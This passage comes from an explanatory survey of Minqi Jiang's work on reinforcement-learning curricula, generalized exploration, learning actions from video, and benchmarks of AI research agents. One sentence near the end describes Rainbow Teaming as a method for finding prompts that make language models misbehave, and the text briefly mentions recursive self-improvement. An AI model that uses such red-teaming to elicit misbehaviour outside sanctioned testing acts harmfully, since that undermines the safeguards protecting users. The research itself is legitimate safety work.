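2. It copies the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead using those probabilities.
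3. It tries the agent's action in the second simulator and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state.
4. The car continues on the original track.

In the experiment, the true chance of ice on a tile varied from track to track, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of 1/16, or about 6%. If 4 of the first 10 tiles are icy, the estimate for the rest of the track becomes (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or about 19%. The agent can therefore practise recovering from a patch of ice without learning to expect ice on 40% of the tiles ahead.

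Jiang and colleagues adapted this idea from Off-Belief Learning, a method Foerster co-developed for teaching cooperating agents not to rely on private codes. They proved that, at equilibrium, SAMPLR's agent makes near-optimal decisions under the true odds, even on levels that are rare in reality.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that researchers can reset to any exact state, and either the true probabilities or an estimate of them from real samples. The curriculum must also be able to produce every situation that can occur in reality. The experiment gave SAMPLR a perfect second simulator and the exact probabilities, so it tested the correction under ideal conditions.

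The table shows average returns on the Formula 1 tracks over ten runs. "True-odds PLR⊥" applies the simple fix from the fruit task.

| Chance of ice per tile | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | True-odds PLR⊥ | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

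SAMPLR lost almost no performance in ordinary conditions and did clearly better at 40% ice. At 60% ice and above, it still had the highest score, but no method produced an agent that could really drive the tracks.

PLR⊥ failed by giving its agents too little practice on ice. They trained on less of it than agents under domain randomization, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more room for regret. This was unexpected, because the worry had been that a curriculum would make the driver too cautious.

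### The minimax library

A standard maze run in these experiments could take a week on one graphics processor (GPU), partly because the mazes ran on an ordinary processor while the neural network trained on the GPU. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) released *minimax*, a software library that runs the whole training loop on the GPU. With 1,024 mazes in parallel, it simulates about 2 million steps per second, compared with 16,000 for the earlier maze software.

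| Method | Earlier code | minimax | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 63 hours | 3 hours | 20× |
| PAIRED | 426 hours | 7 hours | 62× |
| PLR⊥ | 119 hours | 5 hours | 26× |
| ACCEL | 104 hours | 4 hours | 24× |

The advertised speedup of more than 120 times applies only to PAIRED with a newer type of neural network, which cut its training time to about 3 hours. ACCEL's speedup was at most 40 times, using the new network and a version of ACCEL that plays new, replayed and edited levels at the same time.

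The library's results also make ACCEL's lead in mazes look much smaller. Over ten runs, Jiang and colleagues found that ACCEL solved 83% of test mazes and PLR⊥ 82%. With the earlier code, they got 75% and 71%, compared with 90% and 71% in the original ACCEL experiment. They trained for longer and used different settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but the walking results are now better evidence for editing levels than the maze results.

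### Choosing opponents as well as levels

MAESTRO, the method that trains an agent on pairs of level and opponent, extends PLR⊥ to competitive games. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, with Jiang among the co-authors, illustrate the need for pairing with these regrets:

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
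| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

Level 3 and opponent C have the highest averages, but together they give a regret of only 0.4. Level 1 with opponent A gives 0.6.

MAESTRO's opponents are frozen earlier copies of the agent. If they kept learning, the stored regret estimates would soon be out of date. MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest estimated regret, but gives every other opponent a minimum chance of being picked so that the agent doesn't forget how to beat them. As in PLR⊥, the agent learns only from replayed levels.

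Samvelyan and colleagues proved that if training reaches equilibrium in a game where both players can see everything, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy on every level. In laser tag and car racing, MAESTRO agents beat those trained with a curriculum over levels alone or opponents alone. They could also beat specialists trained directly on a test level that the MAESTRO agents had never seen.

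### Levels as code and levels inside world models

ACCEL's edits can only rearrange a level under a fixed set of rules. In his thesis, Jiang suggested that a language model could make more meaningful edits by rewriting a program that describes the level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does this for Craftax, a survival game with fighting, crafting and dungeons. Its method, DiCode, has a language model write each level as a Python program, which can change the game's rules, such as how much damage an enemy does, as well as its map.

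DiCode still creates new levels from old ones. It looks for a parent level that the agent completes at least half the time, but only if the agent completes any existing variants of that level less than a quarter of the time. The language model then gets the parent's description and the agent's success rates, and writes a new level intended to bridge the gap. DiCode keeps PLR's replay rule but scores levels by learnability instead of regret. SPADE still uses regret, as do Mead and colleagues.

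Agents trained this way earned a 17% higher average return in Craftax than the strongest alternative, and won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. DiCode also spends a fifth of its training on the unmodified game, to stop the agent's experience from drifting too far from that game. This safeguard is much simpler than SAMPLR's, and it doesn't correct the odds on the other levels.

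Another line of work replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens after each action. WAKER, a 2023 method that Jiang helped develop, picks the environments where the world model's predictions are worst, because the worst-case regret of an agent trained inside the model can be kept to at most a constant times the model's worst prediction error. *Imagined Autocurricula* moves the curriculum itself into a world model.

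Jiang and colleagues suggested that a world model could also make SAMPLR usable where no resettable simulator exists. The model's prediction errors would then affect the correction, which they avoided by using an exact simulator.

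## Exploration, self-generated training data and AI research agents

ACCEL can keep making mazes harder, but it can't make anything except mazes, so an agent that masters them all still can't do unrelated tasks such as booking a flight. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) that all of AI, including language models, has a version of this problem. Royal Society Open Science published the paper in 2023.

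### The argument for seeking new data

The paper uses a relative definition of generality. Model A is more general than model B on a set of tasks if A is good enough at more of them and at least matches B wherever B is good enough. An "increasingly general intelligence" keeps becoming more general in this sense, and the three authors treat building one as the goal of building a general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

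1. A model's abilities depend on its training data. Supervised learning presupposes that somebody has already collected the right data, and RL presupposes that somebody has built the right simulator.
2. The tasks people care about have no fixed limit and keep changing, so any fixed dataset or simulator leaves some out and goes out of date.
3. A model that trains only on a fixed source will therefore stop gaining abilities at some point.
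4. Collecting more data while the model does its job isn't enough, because the model's own habits determine what it collects.
5. A system that keeps becoming more general must therefore actively seek data that it lacks and can learn from.

Jiang had already made the point about supervised learning in his July 2022 interview with Imbue. The fourth premise is less obvious. Suppose a virtual assistant finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, its training data fills up with Amazon pages, and it gets better at using Amazon. Eventually it never visits a shop with lower prices. In mathematical terms, the assistant has reached a fixed point:

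θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} [L(z, θ)]

D(θ*) is the data that a model with parameters θ* produces when people use it, and L is its error on an item z. The model already fits this data as well as possible, so retraining on it does not change the parameters.

These premises are plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definition. A model that could do every job people do today but had stopped learning would not be increasingly general, yet most people would still call it a general intelligence. Jiang and colleagues also claim that an increasingly general system will eventually overtake any system that isn't increasingly general. This doesn't follow, because a system could master an endless series of mazes without learning to drive, and it would then never overtake a fixed model that can drive.

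### Generalized exploration

Exploration in RL usually takes place inside one environment. The agent tries actions whose results it can't yet predict, or gets a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen. An assistant training in a simulated web might click unfamiliar links, but it can't find a website that the simulator doesn't contain. PLR has the same limit because it only changes how often the agent plays each available level.

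Generalized exploration searches the full space of possible training data, including environments that nobody has built. Jiang and colleagues call the search open-ended if that space has no limit. Generalized exploration also covers supervised learning, because a dataset can be treated as a one-step game in which the model sees an example, its answer is its action, and its reward is the negative of its error.

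They propose choosing the environment m with the highest value of this sum:

C(m, π) + α_D Σᵢ Δ_D(m, mᵢ) − Σₖ αₖ Δ_G(m, mₖ)

C is the learning potential of m for the current policy π. The second term rewards distance from the best environments found so far, which keeps the search diverse. The third, which the authors call grounding, penalizes distance from a set of seed tasks chosen because people care about them. The α weights set how much diversity and grounding count.

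With made-up numbers, one stored task, one seed task and a diversity weight of 1, the assistant's choices might look like this:

| Candidate task | Learning potential | Distance from stored task | Distance from seed task | Score, no grounding | Score, grounding weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another flight-booking site | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A tax return | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
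| A puzzle in an invented alphabet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

With grounding, the assistant learns to do taxes instead of studying the puzzle. What it learns therefore depends heavily on the weights, but Jiang and colleagues leave open how to set them or change them during training. They state explicitly that they are describing a problem, not offering a working algorithm.

In April 2023, The Gradient published Jiang's essay *Software²*, which presents the same idea as a new way of programming. In traditional software, a person writes the instructions. In deep learning, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "Software 2.0", a person supplies examples and a measure of success, and training finds the program. In Software², a person specifies what makes data worth having, and the system finds or generates that data.

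The essay adds that the generated tasks must not contradict each other. For example, 2 + 2 is 4 in base 10 but 11 in base 3. A model trained on both can't learn the right answer unless each question gives the base.

According to the biography at the end of the essay, Jiang was a product manager at Google early in his career. He then founded a startup that automated work with people in the loop, and another company acquired it.

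### Useful novelty, noise and relevance

A system that looks for surprising data may get stuck on noise. For example, an agent guessing coin flips has nothing to learn, but it wins half the time, so the learnability score p(1 − p) from the research on level selection stays at its maximum of 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest modelling the randomness and subtracting it, or averaging prediction error or regret over many attempts. Regret works for coin flips if it compares the agent with the best player who has the same information, since that player also wins half the time. But if it compares the agent with a player who knows the answer, regret stays high, as it did at the junctions with no clue. A more direct test is to train the model briefly and check whether it improves, but doing this for every candidate takes a lot of compute, and it misses skills that take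 a long time to develop.

Relevance is harder to achieve. Jiang and his co-authors concede that an agent with every skill in Minecraft still can't be trusted to drive a car, and that open-ended learning doesn't by itself lead to general intelligence. They propose grounding the search by having people update the seed tasks and weights as it goes on. They suggest the internet as a domain because it keeps growing and contains tasks people want done. Grounding is a reasonable answer, but it relies on people rather than the system to determine what is worth learning. Strong grounding can also exclude odd tasks that would have been useful stepping stones, which they list as an open problem.

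In *The Era of Exploration* (2025), Yiding Jiang credits a paper by his friend Minqi Jiang for his broad use of the term "exploration". He distinguishes between choosing a problem to learn from, which he calls world sampling, and choosing what to try within that problem. The second choice has a fairly clear objective, reducing the model's uncertainty, but he doubts that world sampling has one. He expects people to design environments in their own fields first, and automated systems to learn from those choices later.

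A practical compromise is to let a model invent tasks within material that people already use. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a single language model learns by inserting bugs into real codebases and repairing them. The model needs no human-written bug reports, and using real codebases keeps its tasks close to real programming.

### How the argument has aged

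In 2022, Jiang and colleagues wrote that training on fixed datasets leads to "unavoidable brittleness", and that RL remained largely confined to toy simulations and narrow applications. Fixed data has since taken models much further than their paper suggested. Developers now train a language model on a huge fixed collection of text and then use RL to improve its answers. By August 2026, an agent built on one of these models was winning medals in nearly two-thirds of a set of machine-learning competitions.

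The RL stage fits part of the argument, since the model learns from its own attempts, but people still choose most of the problems. Yiding Jiang adds that RL works on a language model only because earlier training on text already lets the model produce a good answer some of the time. He describes that training as exploration done in advance. If he is right, the first premise holds up well, because somebody has to do the exploring. But the conclusion looks weaker, because the learner can inherit a great deal of exploration from people or from a larger model.

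Continual learning is still an open problem. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

It is also unclear whether data will remain the main constraint. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that automating every job would take millions of recorded examples of each. It replies that AI could first improve its own algorithms, so future systems might need much less data than current ones. In that case, better algorithms could solve part of the problem that Jiang wants to solve through better data.

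### Learning actions from video

Online video is an obvious source of new data, and the exploration paper suggests that an assistant could collect demonstrations from YouTube. But a video of someone playing a game doesn't record which buttons they pressed. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, developed a method called LAPO (Latent Action Policies) that infers the missing actions:

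1. One network sees two consecutive frames and produces a short code for what changed.
2. A second network sees only the earlier frames and the code, and has to predict the next frame. The two networks train together to reduce its error.
3. A policy learns to predict the code from what is on the screen, which amounts to imitating the player in an unknown language of actions.
4. A small amount of labelled data, or practice in the game, translates the codes into real button presses.

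The code has to be short, because otherwise the first network could copy the whole next frame into it and the second could just output that copy. Since both networks already receive the earlier frames, the most efficient thing to encode is what changed, which in a predictable game is mostly the player's action.

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 Procgen games, using about 8 million frames per game from an expert agent. After 4 million steps of practice, LAPO matched the expert's average performance, while an agent trained from scratch reached 44% of it. LAPO beat the expert in nine games. Without practice, LAPO needed fewer than 256 labelled moves to match the agent trained from scratch.

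The codes were messier in games where the screen shows only part of the level, because they also had to describe scenery coming into view. Random events and delayed effects cause similar problems. The videos came from a skilled agent playing simple games, so the experiment didn't show that LAPO could learn from ordinary web video.

The idea has spread to robotics, where the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes LAPO as foundational. The survey also covers Genie, which learns a set of latent actions from unlabelled video and uses them to generate environments that a user can control. According to *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), most later methods learn to act by imitation, while LAPO can also improve through RL. The difference matters for web video because imitation also copies bad players' mistakes.

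Samvelyan's *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) is a method for finding prompts that make language models misbehave. It is less open-ended than the exploration paper's ideal because people choose its prompt categories in advance.

### Can AI agents reproduce research?

A system that generates its own training data could also help design its own training. Axios reported that OpenAI is aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The speedrunning benchmark Jiang worked on at Meta tests the more basic skill of reproducing existing improvements.

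Zhao and colleagues based it on a public contest to train the language model GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the code for one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

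If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9, the agent scores 50%. The agent may also get hints as pseudocode, a written description or a short paper explaining the improvement. The table gives each model's best average score across five ways of organizing its search.

| Model | Pseudocode only | Short paper only | All three hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43% | 25% | 46% |
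| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 34% | 31% |

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. More information sometimes made results worse. One record depended on a programming tool that may have been too recent for two of the models to know about, and giving those models the tool's documentation slightly lowered their scores.

The agents also failed to build on their own work, which leaves them far from Software². In a separate test, the best agent had to start each task from its own previous code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

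These four models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The winning code may also be in newer models' training data, which would make a high score harder to interpret.

### Searching for better machine-learning code

Jiang also co-authored *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that compete in machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. The paper describes such an agent as a search through possible programs. The agent needs a search policy, which picks a program to work on, and operators, which change that program, for example by fixing a bug or combining two solutions.

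They tested agents on 22 competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt. AIDE, the leading earlier agent, searched greedily, always working on its best program so far. More sophisticated searches barely helped with the same operators, but combining them with better operators raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. Running AIDE in the team's software environment raised its medal rate by 10.7 percentage points over the published result, so engineering mattered at least as much as the search.

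The agents also had trouble picking their best program. They chose by validation score, while the competition used separate test data. Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised the medal rate by another 9 to 13 percentage points. Toledo and colleagues called this problem overfitting.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without Jiang, found instead that the main cause was noise in the evaluations. If an agent tries 100 equally good programs and tests each on a different random slice of data, the one that scores highest is just the luckiest. The coin-flip problem also arises when a system searches over code instead of tasks.

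Hambardzumyan and colleagues addressed this problem by testing every program on the same hidden data and keeping a second hidden set for the final choice. Their system also used eight GPUs and agents that could debug their code interactively. After 24 hours, it placed above about 81.5% of entrants on average across 30 competitions, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier system. They also say that noise may have distorted the earlier finding that sophisticated search barely helps.

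*FML-bench* (2026), an independent comparison of agents on 18 research tasks, gives that finding some support. A simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better when improvements were easy to find, and broader search when they were rare. Agents that tried more diverse solutions did not get significantly better results. This is some evidence against a large diversity bonus when the goal is fixed, but the benchmark doesn't test whether diversity helps a system that has to find its own goals.

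MLE-bench has become the "de facto" test for these agents, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026). Iris, an agent from *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) that uses Claude Opus 4.6, had a medal rate of 64.9% across all 75 competitions, with only 12 hours for each. Its rate was 80.3% on the low-complexity competitions, the closest match to those in the 2025 study, and 44.4% on the hardest. Much of the gain since 2025 probably comes from better language models, since another agent using the same model reached 63.1% overall.

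Jiang's own later papers, *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* and *Hyperagents*, move closer to self-improvement.

### On general intelligence and risk

Jiang is optimistic about building more general systems. In his essay in The Gradient, he expected widely useful ones "soon", and wrote that human guidance would probably be crucial to keep them working on tasks people want done. The exploration paper rejects definitions of intelligence that average performance over every computable environment, because no computer can calculate that average. It instead proposes a gradual path in which a single agent keeps learning new skills.

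His 2023 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk includes chapters on open-endedness and the intelligence explosion (about ten minutes) and on Software 2.0 and interpretability, or how well people can understand what a trained network is doing (about three minutes). The published summary mentions "interpretability concerns" without explaining them and gives no position on whether an intelligence explosion is likely. In the speedrunning paper, Zhao and colleagues mention speculation that research agents could start a loop of recursive self-improvement, but set the question aside for a "more modest goal".

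Jiang and colleagues discuss mostly practical risks. A badly trained robot could be dangerous in the real world. Retraining on a model's own output can make recommendations more extreme or lending more unequal, and choosing data for its learning value can bias a model in ways that harm people. The authors list safe data collection as an open problem but also argue that continual exploration would help keep models aligned with people's changing values. Neither the paper nor the essay estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe, predicts when an intelligence explosion might happen, or takes a position on slowing AI development.
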